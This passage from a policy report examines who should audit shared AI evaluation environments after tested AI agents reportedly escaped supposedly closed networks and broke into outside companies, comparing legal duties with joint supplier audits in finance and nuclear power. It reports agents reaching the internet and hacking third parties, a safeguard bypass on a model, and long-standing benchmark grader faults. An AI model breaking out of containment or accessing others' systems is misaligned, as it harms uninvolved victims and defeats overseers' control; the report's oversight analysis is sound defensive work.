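An auditor could ask for each of these items and see who had approved the restart. The guidance also advises investigators to have people verify key facts and to cross-check those facts with models from a different family. The Hugging Face investigation fell short of the cross-checking advice because its AI reader was one of the models involved in the attack.

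After an incident, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach its final target. They should also share lessons with model developers, evaluation providers and infrastructure providers. Once they have met any legal reporting duties, they can voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA.

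Those centres could notice a shared fault that no single developer would recognise. If two developers each reported an unexpected connection at the same evaluator, staff could ask the evaluator about its other customers. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is speculation, but the government cannot reliably confirm it or rule it out while reporting is voluntary.

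### Compensation and official inquiries

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, so a company that suffers a break-in during someone else's test can't sue under it, though the Act leaves other legal remedies in place. In California, SB 813 makes an audit that followed a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could use the audit as evidence of care, and the victim could reply that the auditor had never examined the evaluator's network.

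Hacking laws don't fit these accidents well. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A developer whose staff believed the network was closed has a strong defence. That defence would weaken if the staff had seen evidence of outside connections and continued the test.

Negligence is a more natural basis for a claim. The victim would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused its loss. It could sue the developer for supplying a model with reduced safeguards and the evaluator for leaving the connection open. If the loss was purely financial, the victim might have trouble recovering it, because many US courts restrict such claims in negligence cases. The defendants could also point to the victim's own poor security, as Irregular did when it described the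 website with the matching name.

A contract between the developer and the evaluator can settle which of them eventually pays, but an outsider can still sue either one. The National Law Review expects the ten federal practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although they are not legal guidance. If courts used them that way, a defendant that had never tested its outgoing connections would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. That legal risk could give evaluators a stronger reason to follow the practices than the practices themselves do.

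Fear of lawsuits can also discourage openness. The same commentary advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, so that they can keep the findings out of court. This may be sound advice for one company, but following it makes the findings harder to share with the evaluator's other customers. A contract could require prompt notice of the technical fault, the dates and the affected runs, while leaving each company's analysis of blame confidential.

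On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-ins cannot have prompted it. Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta in August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate probe of OpenAI over Hugging Face in September. These inquiries can make a company explain itself, but they begin with the developers, and neither senator can order Irregular to share its logs with its other customers.

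### One fault, four developers

Suppose four large developers all use the faulty gateway from the earlier example from 3 March to 10 June, and every rule above is in force. In Illinois, each developer hires its own auditor. The auditors ask about the evaluator, but their legal right of access covers only the developers' records unless the contracts extend it.

Even if each auditor did inspect the gateway once a year, on a random date, the timing would be a problem. The fault lasts 99 days, so one auditor has a 99/365, or 27%, chance of visiting while it is open. If the four choose their dates independently, the chance that at least one does so is

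1 − (1 − 99/365)^4 ≈ 72%.

The developers would have paid for four inspections of the same machine and still faced a 28% chance of missing the fault. One connection test after the engineer installed the new settings would have been much more likely to catch it. An annual audit is more useful for checking whether the evaluator runs such a test after every change.

On 10 June, developer B finds the open connection. If no one has suffered serious harm, B does not have to report it to Illinois, and probably not to the AI Office. The federal practices encourage B and the evaluator to treat the fault as a near-miss and share what they learned. These instruments do not legally require either of them to warn the other three developers, whose models may be running at that moment. If a model then breaks into a small company and copies some data, the practices call for notifying the victim, but the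 Illinois reporting duty still does not apply.

Only the federal practices are written for evaluators in that role, and they are voluntary. California's registry applies to an evaluator that also sells compliance audits, but its duties cover how the evaluator audits others. Everywhere else, an evaluator's obligations depend on what the developer puts in the contract.

| Instrument | Who bears the duty | Who may audit | Does it reach an evaluator's environment? | Who receives the result |
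|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Only through the developer's framework and contracts | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies |
| California SB 813 | The state agency and designated auditors; no developer has to hire one | Organisations that the state designates, though others may still audit | Only if the parties agree | The law does not specify; the state gets annual reports on auditors' methods |
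| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law, from 2029 | Registered auditors who did not build or run the system for the audited company | Only if the audit's scope and access include it | The audited company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Qualified independent evaluators test the model; the Commission may appoint experts | No express duty to inspect it | The developer and the AI Office |
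| White House Accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | An external auditor | Unclear | Unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, voluntarily | Independent external auditors | Yes, if the evaluator follows them | No fixed recipient for audits; incident reports go to affected parties and, voluntarily, to government |

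## Joint audits of shared suppliers in finance and nuclear power

Companies in other industries shared suppliers long before AI developers shared evaluators. Many employers use the same payroll processor, many banks use the same cloud company, and many nuclear plants buy parts from the same manufacturer. A shared supplier would spend much of its time answering the same questions if every customer sent its own auditors, but it would go unaudited if every customer left the job to the others.

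In accounting, a shared supplier hires one auditor and its customers rely on the report. EU law lets financial firms pool their audits of technology suppliers and puts the most important suppliers under a supervisor. Nuclear utilities send joint teams of their own auditors to shared suppliers. Under all three arrangements, a customer can use an audit that someone else carried out but is still responsible for relying on it.

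### One report for many customers

A payroll processor's mistakes end up in its customers' accounts, so each customer's auditor needs evidence about the processor's controls, the steps that prevent or catch mistakes. Under the international standard ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), one "service auditor" can provide that evidence to all of them. The processor describes its system in writing, lists what its controls should achieve, and declares the controls fit for that purpose. The service auditor tests those claims and reports on them to the customers and their auditors. American accountants call this kind of report SOC 1 and use a similar one, SOC 2, for matters such as security.

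There are two types of report. A type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A type 2 report covers a period and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during it, with details of the tests and their results. Under *AS 2601*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, a type 1 report can help auditors plan an audit but is not evidence that the controls work. In the earlier example, an engineer installed the faulty gateway settings on 3 March, so a type 1 report on the evaluator's network dated 1 March would not have revealed them.

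A type 2 audit can efficiently find repeated lapses. Suppose an evaluator changes its network settings 200 times in six months and promises to test for internet access after every change, but its engineers skip the test ten times. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random and asks for the test results has about a 75% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the engineers skipped the test only once, the chance of finding it would fall to 12.5%.

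ISAE 3402 also gives the service auditor better access than METR had at OpenAI. The supplier must agree to provide all relevant records and unrestricted access to any staff the auditor needs evidence from. The auditor must turn down the work if its scope would be too narrow to be useful to customers. If the supplier asks to change the scope partway through, the auditor needs to see a reasonable justification.

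The supplier still has a lot of influence because it hires the auditor and, under the PCAOB standard, decides which type of report to commission. The standard recommends discussing this choice with customers. An evaluator worried about what an auditor might find could choose a type 1 report, and a developer that did not know the difference between the types might accept it.

### The customer's own controls

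Some of a supplier's controls work only if the customer does its part. Accountants call the customer's part "complementary user entity controls", and the supplier has to list any that its own controls depend on. The audit firm Linford & Co gives the example of a supplier that cannot remove a former employee's access to its system because the customer never reported that the employee had left. The firm also regards a report without such a list as possibly incomplete.

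OpenExamPrep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, gives the example of a payroll processor that relies on its customer to approve changes to the staff list and review the payroll before money goes out. Suppose one customer does neither, and in February a clerk there adds an invented employee on $4,000 a month. The processor confirms that the request came from an authorised user, works out the tax correctly and sends the money to the clerk's bank account. By the end of December it has made 11 payments totalling $44,000.

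The processor has done everything it promised, so its type 2 report can truthfully record that every control worked. Customers that approve their own changes can rely on the report, but the customer with the dishonest clerk cannot, because the report's assurance depends on an approval that never took place.

If the customer's auditor reads only the opinion at the front of the report, the fraud may go unnoticed. The problem should be obvious to an auditor who reads the list of customer controls and asks to see the approvals. AS 2601 mentions that a customer might check some of the processor's payroll by recalculating it, but this would not reveal the fraud because the sums for the invented employee are correct. Comparing the names on the payroll with personnel records would expose it.

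A similar report on an AI evaluator might assume that each developer does the following:

- Confirms that the prompt describes the network the evaluator has actually built.
- Watches the requests to its model for signs of data from the public internet.
- Withdraws the evaluator's access to the model when the test ends.

A developer that ignored the list could still run an unsafe test in an environment that had passed its audit. But each developer could at least see from the list that it was responsible for comparing the prompt with the network.

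The customer's auditor also can't pass responsibility to the service auditor. Under AS 2601, the customer's auditor must judge whether the shared report covers the right controls and whether the tests were thorough and recent enough. It should ask about the service auditor's reputation, and it may visit the service auditor, study its test plans or request more work. It can't cite the report as part of the basis for its own opinion. If it can't get enough evidence, it must qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

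The arrangement is weaker when the service auditor discovers something that customers need to know. If the auditor finds fraud, illegal acts or uncorrected errors that might affect customers, it has to ask the supplier's managers whether they have told them. If the managers have not and won't, the auditor goes to the supplier's audit committee, and if that fails, it should consider resigning. The standard contains no instruction for the auditor to warn the customers itself. An evaluator's customers would need a faster warning, because their models might be running on an open network in the meantime.

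### Subcontractors

An evaluator often rents its machines from a cloud company, so an audit of only the evaluator's staff and software may leave out part of the test environment. ISAE 3402 allows two ways of handling a subcontractor. Under the inclusive method, the service auditor also examines the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does, but the audit excludes its controls.

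The carve-out is by far the more common choice because the supplier can complete its audit without the subcontractor's cooperation, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the supplier must still describe the controls it expects the subcontractor to have and how it monitors them. The customer's auditor then has to get evidence about the subcontractor's controls elsewhere, usually from the subcontractor's own report. PCAOB's *AI 18*, an official interpretation of AS 2601, extends the auditor's duties to subcontractors in this way.

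Two clean audit reports may still leave a customer relying on a firewall that nobody has audited. Suppose an evaluator's report excludes "network security" as the cloud company's responsibility. The cloud company's report covers its buildings and equipment, but lists firewall rules among the settings its customers must get right. As one of those customers, the evaluator is responsible for the rules, but neither auditor has checked them. A developer would have to compare the two reports to notice.

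These standards describe how auditors should use shared reports, but they are not evidence that auditors do so or that the reports prevent losses. They also depend on an established profession, because the service auditor must follow a code of ethics, belong to a firm with approved quality controls and judge the supplier against suitable criteria. ISAE 3402 applies only to controls that affect financial reporting, so an evaluator would need a broader standard such as SOC 2, and someone would have to decide what a safe test environment must achieve.

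A listed company must have its own auditor, who has professional reasons to read the supplier's report critically. AI developers do not yet need an auditor for their safety practices. Until Illinois' audit requirement takes effect in 2028, a developer could file an evaluator's report without reading most of it.

### Pooled audits under EU law

Banks depend so heavily on outside technology that a failure at one large supplier could disrupt many of them at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Each firm stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when it hands work to a supplier.

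DORA also requires a firm's contract with any supplier that supports a critical or important function to give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would infringe the rights of the supplier's other clients, for instance by exposing their data, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Most evaluators' contracts with AI developers are confidential, so it is hard to know whether they contain anything similar.

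A supplementary regulation allows firms to organise a pooled audit with other customers of the same supplier. A firm can also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for critical or important functions it may not rely on them alone indefinitely. Pooling reduces the number of visits and lets smaller firms share specialists they could not afford separately. Each firm still has to make sure the audit covered the services it uses. For example, a pooled audit of a cloud company's data storage is of little use to a bank that rents only computing power.

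### The Lead Overseer

DORA adds direct supervision of the supplier, which no group of customers could create by contract. Three EU authorities share this task, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, they designate certain suppliers as critical and appoint one of the three authorities as Lead Overseer of each.

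ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began their search for critical suppliers by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. Suppliers they judged critical could object before the final decision. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that other suppliers may ask to be designated.

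The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical third-party providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies (HSF Kramer, *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*), including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The total was still 19 when Sikder reported on the authorities' annual review in April (*EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, 2026).

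The overseers can examine how a supplier manages risk, including its security, subcontracting and incident reporting procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025). They can also inspect its premises. They can penalize a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but they address weaknesses through recommendations, and the supplier can explain why it won't follow one. If the risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

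It is too early to know whether this works. Supervision only began in 2026, with about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two for each company on the list. The nineteen designations do not show that anyone has found or prevented a fault. Designation could do some harm if banks assumed that the overseer would do their checking for them. PayTechLaw emphasises that firms' own responsibility has not changed, and that they should use the overseers' conclusions to manage their risks.

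AI evaluation has neither the registers nor the supervisor, though the registers would be much easier to copy. If each large developer had given a regulator a list of its outside evaluators, the regulator would have known before the first break-in that at least four of them used Irregular. It could have asked how Irregular isolated its tests, and in July it could have warned every customer on the same day. There are so few large developers and evaluators that the regulator could identify the critical suppliers without DORA's elaborate process.

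The last resort, telling customers to leave a supplier, would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. A bank can move to another cloud company, though at great expense. A developer that could no longer use its main evaluator might find that the alternatives lacked the necessary skills, and then have to either delay a model's release or test it less.

### Nuclear utilities that audit together

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. One of the licence conditions, Criterion VII of 10 CFR 50 Appendix B, requires "the applicant or designee" to assess how well suppliers control quality, at intervals that depend on the importance, complexity and quantity of the goods. Each licence holder keeps its own list of approved suppliers and must audit them to keep them on it.

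If 20 utilities each audited the same pump manufacturer every three years, the manufacturer would have a new team of auditors about every eight weeks, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newsletter, *The Vendor Times*. To avoid this, the utilities founded a joint body in 1989, now called the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC). All the American nuclear utilities and several foreign ones took part. NUPIC coordinates joint audits of selected suppliers that serve five or more of its members, using standard checklists.

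NUPIC assigns one member to lead each audit. In its early years, a committee of members drew up the schedule, according to an old NUPIC procedure. The lead utility provides the team leader, and other members contribute auditors and technical specialists. The team works under the lead utility's quality programme, which the NRC has already approved, so the other members have a known standard by which to judge the work. Larson (2022), in *Audit Team & Supplier Interface*, gives the timetable:

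| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6–8 months before | The team leader normally agrees a date with the supplier |
| 90 days before | NUPIC users receive a draft worksheet, and the team leader asks what they want the audit to cover |
| 30 days before | The team leader sends out the plan, assigns the work and verifies the auditors' qualifications |
| Audit week | The team collects evidence and discusses the facts with the supplier every day |
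| As soon as the audit ends | The team leader updates the shared database |
| Within 30 days | The supplier receives the report |
| By day 40 | The team leader submits the report and completed checklist for the database, and all members then receive notice |
| Every 120 days | The team leader updates the database on any open findings |
| After 365 days | The team leader has to justify to the utilities any finding that is still open |

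Affected utilities hear about a significant finding immediately, before the report comes out. The supplier must identify the cause of each finding, correct it and reply to the lead utility in writing. If a finding is seriously overdue, NUPIC's steering committee takes over. The supplier enters lesser faults, called deficiencies, in its own system for corrections, and the next audit team checks the result.

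Three features of this timetable would suit a shared AI evaluator. Every customer can influence the scope before the audit begins, everyone knows who is leading it, and no customer has to wait for another to pass on bad news.

Utilities normally repeat an audit every 36 months. NEI's *EB 16-28a*, a bulletin from the industry's trade association, encourages them to use the full interval plus a grace period of up to 25%, for a maximum of 45 months. Even 36 months would be far too long for an AI test network, because a single audit on a random date in that period would have about a 9% chance of falling within the 99 days that the gateway in the earlier example was open. The interval makes more sense for a parts manufacturer, because the audit examines how the manufacturer controls quality, and it tests its own products between audits.

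### Why each plant still has to answer

The word "designee" in Criterion VII allows another organisation to do the assessment, but doesn't release the licence holder from its duty. NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Related Vendor Inspection Findings* describes licence holders as "ultimately responsible for vendor oversight and vendor performance". A plant that uses a NUPIC audit led by another utility must therefore decide for itself whether the audit covered the parts it buys and whether to keep the supplier on its list, and it remains responsible if a part fails.

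This resembles the distinction between carrying out a check and being responsible for it. Every nuclear utility answers to one regulator, which can act against its licence. AI developers need no such licence, so a contract or a public commitment would have to hold them accountable instead.

Joint audits have not ended separate ones. After a NUPIC audit in July 2024, the software company ETAP had 11 more audits by August 2026, according to ETAP's *QA Audits*. One was by the NRC, three were for a general quality certificate, and the other seven were by or for other companies in the nuclear industry, most of which aren't utilities. Contractors to the US Department of Energy have their own joint scheme for the same reason as the utilities. EFCOG's *JSEP Supplier Evaluation Governing Document* (2021) says that several organisations repeatedly evaluate the same suppliers against similar criteria,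 usually every three years.

### The regulator watches the auditors

The NRC inspects some suppliers itself but relies on NUPIC's audits as an acceptable alternative, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*. NRC inspectors accompany some of the NUPIC teams to make sure that the audits remain acceptable.

According to NRC (2024), the observers follow the auditors around the factory, read the same documents and form their own view of the supplier so they can judge whether the team is missing anything. They may not direct the audit. If the team overlooks a problem, the observers wait at least until the daily team meeting to raise it with the leader, to see whether the auditors find it themselves. Any disagreement goes into a written report. NUPIC's own reports are not public, but the NRC publishes many of its observers' reports.

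In February and March 2018, for example, NextEra Energy led an audit of Joseph Oat Corporation, a manufacturer of heat exchangers in Camden, New Jersey. The team had seven auditors and a technical specialist from six companies, plus two trainees. The auditors spent a quarter to a third of their time on the factory floor. They presented six deficiencies and six potential findings. The potential findings concerned Joseph Oat's supervision of its own suppliers, among other matters. The auditors concluded that product quality had not suffered, but the team leader planned to recommend a smaller audit before the next full one.

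Kavanagh (2018), in *Trip Report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff*, reports that the NRC's two observers thought the audit team capable and willing to challenge the company. They also thought that auditors needed to balance completing the checklist against examining the technical work, and that such a large team could burden a small company. The concern about team size would also apply to an evaluator as small as Irregular.

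The example is encouraging, but the NRC's observers could judge only what they saw in one week. If they and NUPIC's auditors had both missed a defect, the report would have looked much the same.

### What auditors have missed

The clearest audit failures date from before NUPIC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-35* (1988) describes suppliers whose customers had audited them and found little wrong. NRC inspectors then found two violations and 17 other failures to meet requirements at one of them, Air Balance. At Nutherm International, they found failures in six areas. Several utilities had already inspected Nutherm, but only one had noticed any problem, and it misinterpreted what it had found.

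If four independent audits each had an even chance of catching a problem, all four would miss it only one time in 16. The NRC chose these cases because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate. But they suggest that the audits had the same weaknesses, perhaps because every team accepted similar paperwork. The NRC reminded utilities to verify the basis for suppliers' certificates. More audits of the same kind might have added little, as Norman's point about independent checks suggests.

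In one of the cases, General Public Utilities and the engineering company Bechtel jointly inspected Nuclear Energy Services, which was making canisters for the damaged core of the Three Mile Island reactor. They described the results as unsatisfactory on the cover of their report, but recorded no formal failures and asked for only one correction, a test procedure that the contract already required. NRC inspectors later found 22 departures from the supplier's own quality programme. NUPIC's rules on written responses, progress updates and overdue findings address this sort of failure, in which auditors notice a problem but little is done about it.

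In another case, there may have been no audit until parts failed. California Controls made parts for the emergency diesel generators that IMO Delaval supplied to nuclear plants. After several parts failed, Delaval audited California Controls and found no objective evidence that it had tested its products. The NRC did not know whether any plant had ever audited the company. The plants were at the end of a chain of suppliers, and each could easily have assumed that someone closer to the manufacturer had checked.

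A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, required Delaval to report the fault to the NRC, and it did. The regulation requires suppliers as well as plants to report serious defects, so the NRC can learn of a fault without waiting for the next audit and then alert every plant that might have the part. None of the AI laws examined earlier places a comparable duty on evaluators.

Evidence from the period since 1989 is harder to interpret. In the year to September 2025, the NRC carried out 13 supplier inspections and recorded eight failures to meet requirements, according to its December 2025 newsletter. These failures show that defects remain, but the newsletter doesn't identify which suppliers NUPIC had audited or when, so it is unclear whether NUPIC missed them.

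The NRC's inspector general found counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts in operating plants in 2022. The inspector general said the number is unknown because plants generally don't have to track such parts. The criticism was of the NRC's oversight and did not single out joint audits, but without a count of the bad parts, nobody can say how many the audits keep out. An AI scheme could avoid this problem by recording every fault that emerges at an evaluator after an audit and checking whether the last audit had covered what failed.

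The NRC has also been observing fewer audits. It observed three in the 2022 financial year and three in the next, according to its newsletters, but only one in 2025. At the planned 80 hours per audit, the 2025 total is about two weeks' work for one inspector. The NRC also cancelled its June 2026 workshop for suppliers and utilities because its staff were busy with a new law and a presidential order on reforming the agency. The utilities still have their duties, but there is less outside checking of how well they perform them.

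### The standard behind the checklist

NUPIC's members can share an audit because they want the same things from a supplier. Appendix B applies to all the American plants, and most quality programmes follow NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. NQA-1 and its predecessors are the only such standards the NRC has endorsed as meeting Appendix B, according to NEI's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025).

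AI developers have no equivalent. The lists of practices from Anthropic, AISI and the American agencies are only months old, and developers disagree about issues like internet access. But a joint audit could begin with the few questions on which they agree. One is whether a supposedly closed network is actually closed. The answer doesn't depend on what the model is there to do, and every developer that used Irregular would have wanted the same answer.

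The trade association also reports that few suppliers now have NQA-1 programmes, because plant closures shrank the market and the programmes are expensive to maintain. It has proposed that plants accept suppliers with a more common certificate, ISO 9001, provided the plants identify what the certificate leaves out and add requirements to cover it. The NRC was still reviewing the proposal in December 2025. Joint audits of evaluators could likewise leave AI developers with even fewer evaluators to choose from if the requirements were too demanding for small firms.

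## The cases compared, and one pipeline's audit duties assigned

AI developers could audit jointly, as the nuclear utilities do, but they would first have to decide what to check and who is responsible for each check. The faults at Irregular, at AISI and in SWE-bench went uncorrected for different reasons, and the remedy for one would not have fixed the others.

| | Irregular's test environment | AISI's July test | SWE-bench Verified |
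|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the faulty part | Irregular owned the network; Anthropic's prompt contradicted it | AISI | OpenAI and the benchmark's authors |
| Who could have seen the fault | Irregular, in its settings and logs; each developer, in its own transcripts | AISI, or anyone who compared the prompt with the network rules | Anyone, because the problems and tests are public |
| Who found it | Anthropic | AISI's security team | Epoch AI's reviewers in part, then OpenAI |
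| How long it stood | About six months, perhaps with gaps | Three days in this test, longer as a practice | 18 months |
| Who heard, and when | Irregular after four days, OpenAI after six, the public from the seventh | OpenAI after six days, the public after seven | Everyone at once, when OpenAI published |

Luck played a part in all three discoveries. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had an accident, AISI's alarm went off because an agent used Tor, and OpenAI audited Verified because scores had nearly stopped rising.

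In the Irregular case, neither of two companies took on the duty to compare the prompt with the network. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude suits a company reviewing its own mistakes, but an engineer can't tell from it which checks to do. If Irregular and all four customers adopted it, five organisations would feel responsible for the same connection and none would know whether another had tested it, so one of them has to be assigned the job.

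AISI was already accountable for the whole test, so naming an accountable party would have changed nothing there. AISI had no written rule about the internet, and an outside auditor could have asked to see one.

SWE-bench's settings were public and no rule was missing, but nobody had the responsibility or the funding to do the upkeep it needed. Anyone could have seen its fault, and that fault lasted the longest of the three, as we would expect from the volunteer's dilemma. Three cases can't establish a pattern, though, and AISI's fault was brief partly because its test was brief.

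Google's incidents show that a developer can be satisfied with its own checks while a shared fault persists. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. About two months later, Meta's model could still reach the internet from Irregular's environment. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google also notified the authorities, but notifying them does not warn an evaluator's other customers unless somebody passes the message on.

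### Five ways to divide the work

Four developers might all use the same three evaluators, which rent their machines from one cloud contractor. If every developer audits every evaluator, they carry out 4 × 3 = 12 audits, and each evaluator receives four audit teams. If the developers share audits, they need only three. Auditing the cloud contractor as well brings the totals to 16 separate audits or four shared ones.

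Sharing saves work if a joint audit takes less than four times as long as a separate one, but it reduces redundancy. If each audit catches 70% of faults, four independent audits catch 1 − 0.3^4, or 99%, while one joint audit catches 70%. The developers could instead send two joint teams to each evaluator and keep the first team's findings from the second. That would take six audits instead of 12 and catch 91%. The 99% holds only if the four teams share no blind spots.

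| Who checks | Clarity | Independence | Outside audits of the evaluators | Confidentiality between developers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Poor: each can wait for the others | Good on the network, poor on its own prompt | 12 | Poor: rivals' staff inspect shared machines | Slow: four visits to each evaluator |
| The evaluator certifies itself | Good | None | 0 | Good | Fits into 48 hours |
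| Customers jointly | Good, if one of them leads | Fair: all of them want their results on time | 3 | Fair, if the team sees only network settings | Too slow for every job |
| An independent auditor that reports to all | Good | Good, if no customer can choose it or veto its report | 3 | Good, if the auditor is secure | Too slow for every job |
| A public body | Good, if a law names it | Good, unless it also tests models | 3, at public expense | Good, if the law protects secrets | Probably the slowest |

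Self-certification does well on everything except independence, but its lack of independence is a serious weakness. Irregular did check the company name it invented, but missed a real domain. Careful organisations also overlook things. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers who probed its systems in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. They failed, but an outsider had found the mistake.

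Customers have inspected dangerous equipment together before. Tech Policy Press traces the German inspection body TÜV to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. As the insurer, the association presumably lost money when its inspectors missed a fault. AI developers have less at stake in a test network because a break-in usually harms somebody else.

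An independent auditor would avoid this conflict only under certain terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with developers, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Applying the second condition to auditors could exclude some of the best-qualified security firms, since the developers may already be their clients.

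The forum's standard, AEF-1, may be looser. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. He also says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Competitor control would be especially damaging here, because an auditor controlled by one of the four developers would be inspecting machines the other three use.

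The auditor must also be free to report. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But if each of four customers had such a veto, any one of them could stop the other three from learning about a fault.

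The White House Accord may not provide an auditor of this kind. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the signatories' pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The "or" seems to let a developer keep the pledge by hiring another evaluator, whose test environment would then need an audit.

Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for a network audit than for most outside reviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on data about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. An Anthropic co-founder defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive information. To confirm that a network is closed, an auditor needs firewall rules, version numbers, dates and the results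 of connection tests, none of which reveals how a developer trains its models. Transcripts are more sensitive, so the auditor should read them on the evaluator's machines and take away only its findings, to avoid holding four rivals' secrets that attackers could steal.

Evaluation jobs are too short for an outsider to audit every one. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a job, whereas Anthropic initially gave METR eight weeks to investigate the break-ins. Public bodies face the same problem. AISI got round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

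Most checks before a 48-hour job are short. Once automated, a connection test and a search for matching names take minutes, and the full set of these checks might take two hours, or about 4% of the job. The supervised escape attempt that Anthropic asks for could take much longer. The runs that ended in break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours, and an attempt that long would use up 21% to 71% of the job. An evaluator could make the long attempt with an older model whenever the environment changes, and a short one with the new model before each job. But the short attempt would miss a way out that the new model finds only after many hours.

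The best arrangement therefore divides the work between the evaluator and an independent auditor. The evaluator carries out the checks every time, because nobody else is fast enough. The auditor visits every three months and after major changes, repeats some of the checks unannounced, and sends the same report to all four developers. The developers split the bill, and the auditor is drawn by lot from a list of qualified firms so that no customer chooses it. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, so it could probably afford the audits itself. A small non-profit might not be able to, and an evaluator that pays its own auditor has some influence over it.

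### Who does what

The allocation below is a reasoned example that no one has adopted as a standard. The duty officer is a member of the evaluator's staff who can end any customer's runs without asking a manager. The joint auditor is the firm drawn by lot.

| Check | Who carries it out | Accountable party | Auditor, and how it audits | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Evaluator's network engineer, from every machine, before each job and after each change | Evaluator | Joint auditor repeats the test unannounced | Duty officer |
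| Agreement of prompt and configuration | Developer's test lead, using the results of the connection test | Developer | Joint auditor compares the two for a sample of jobs | Developer's test lead, by cutting off the model |
| Name collisions | An engineer at the evaluator who did not write the scenario | Evaluator | Joint auditor looks up a sample of names | Duty officer |
| Leftovers between customers | Evaluator's operations engineer, who removes outside accounts, credentials and files | Evaluator | Joint auditor plants a harmless marker and looks for it in the next customer's environment | Duty officer |
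| Solvable tasks | An engineer at the evaluator, who solves each task by the intended route | Evaluator | A security tester from the joint auditor tries a sample | Duty officer |
| Grader accuracy | Reviewers whom the benchmark's owner pays | Benchmark's owner | Programmers from the joint auditor review flagged and unflagged problems | Duty officer, if the owner suspends that version |
| Live monitoring | Evaluator's monitoring engineer | Evaluator | Joint auditor stages a harmless breach of scope | Duty officer, or the developer's on-call engineer |
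| Run records | Evaluator's harness engineer | Evaluator | Joint auditor traces random outside connections to transcripts | Duty officer, who starts no job without a record |
| Notice to all customers | Evaluator's incident lead | Evaluator | Joint auditor holds the customer list and receives a copy of every notice | Duty officer, for every customer on the faulty version |

The evaluator is responsible for seven of the nine checks because it controls the machines. Giving one party so many checks would be dangerous without an outside auditor, as AISI's test showed.

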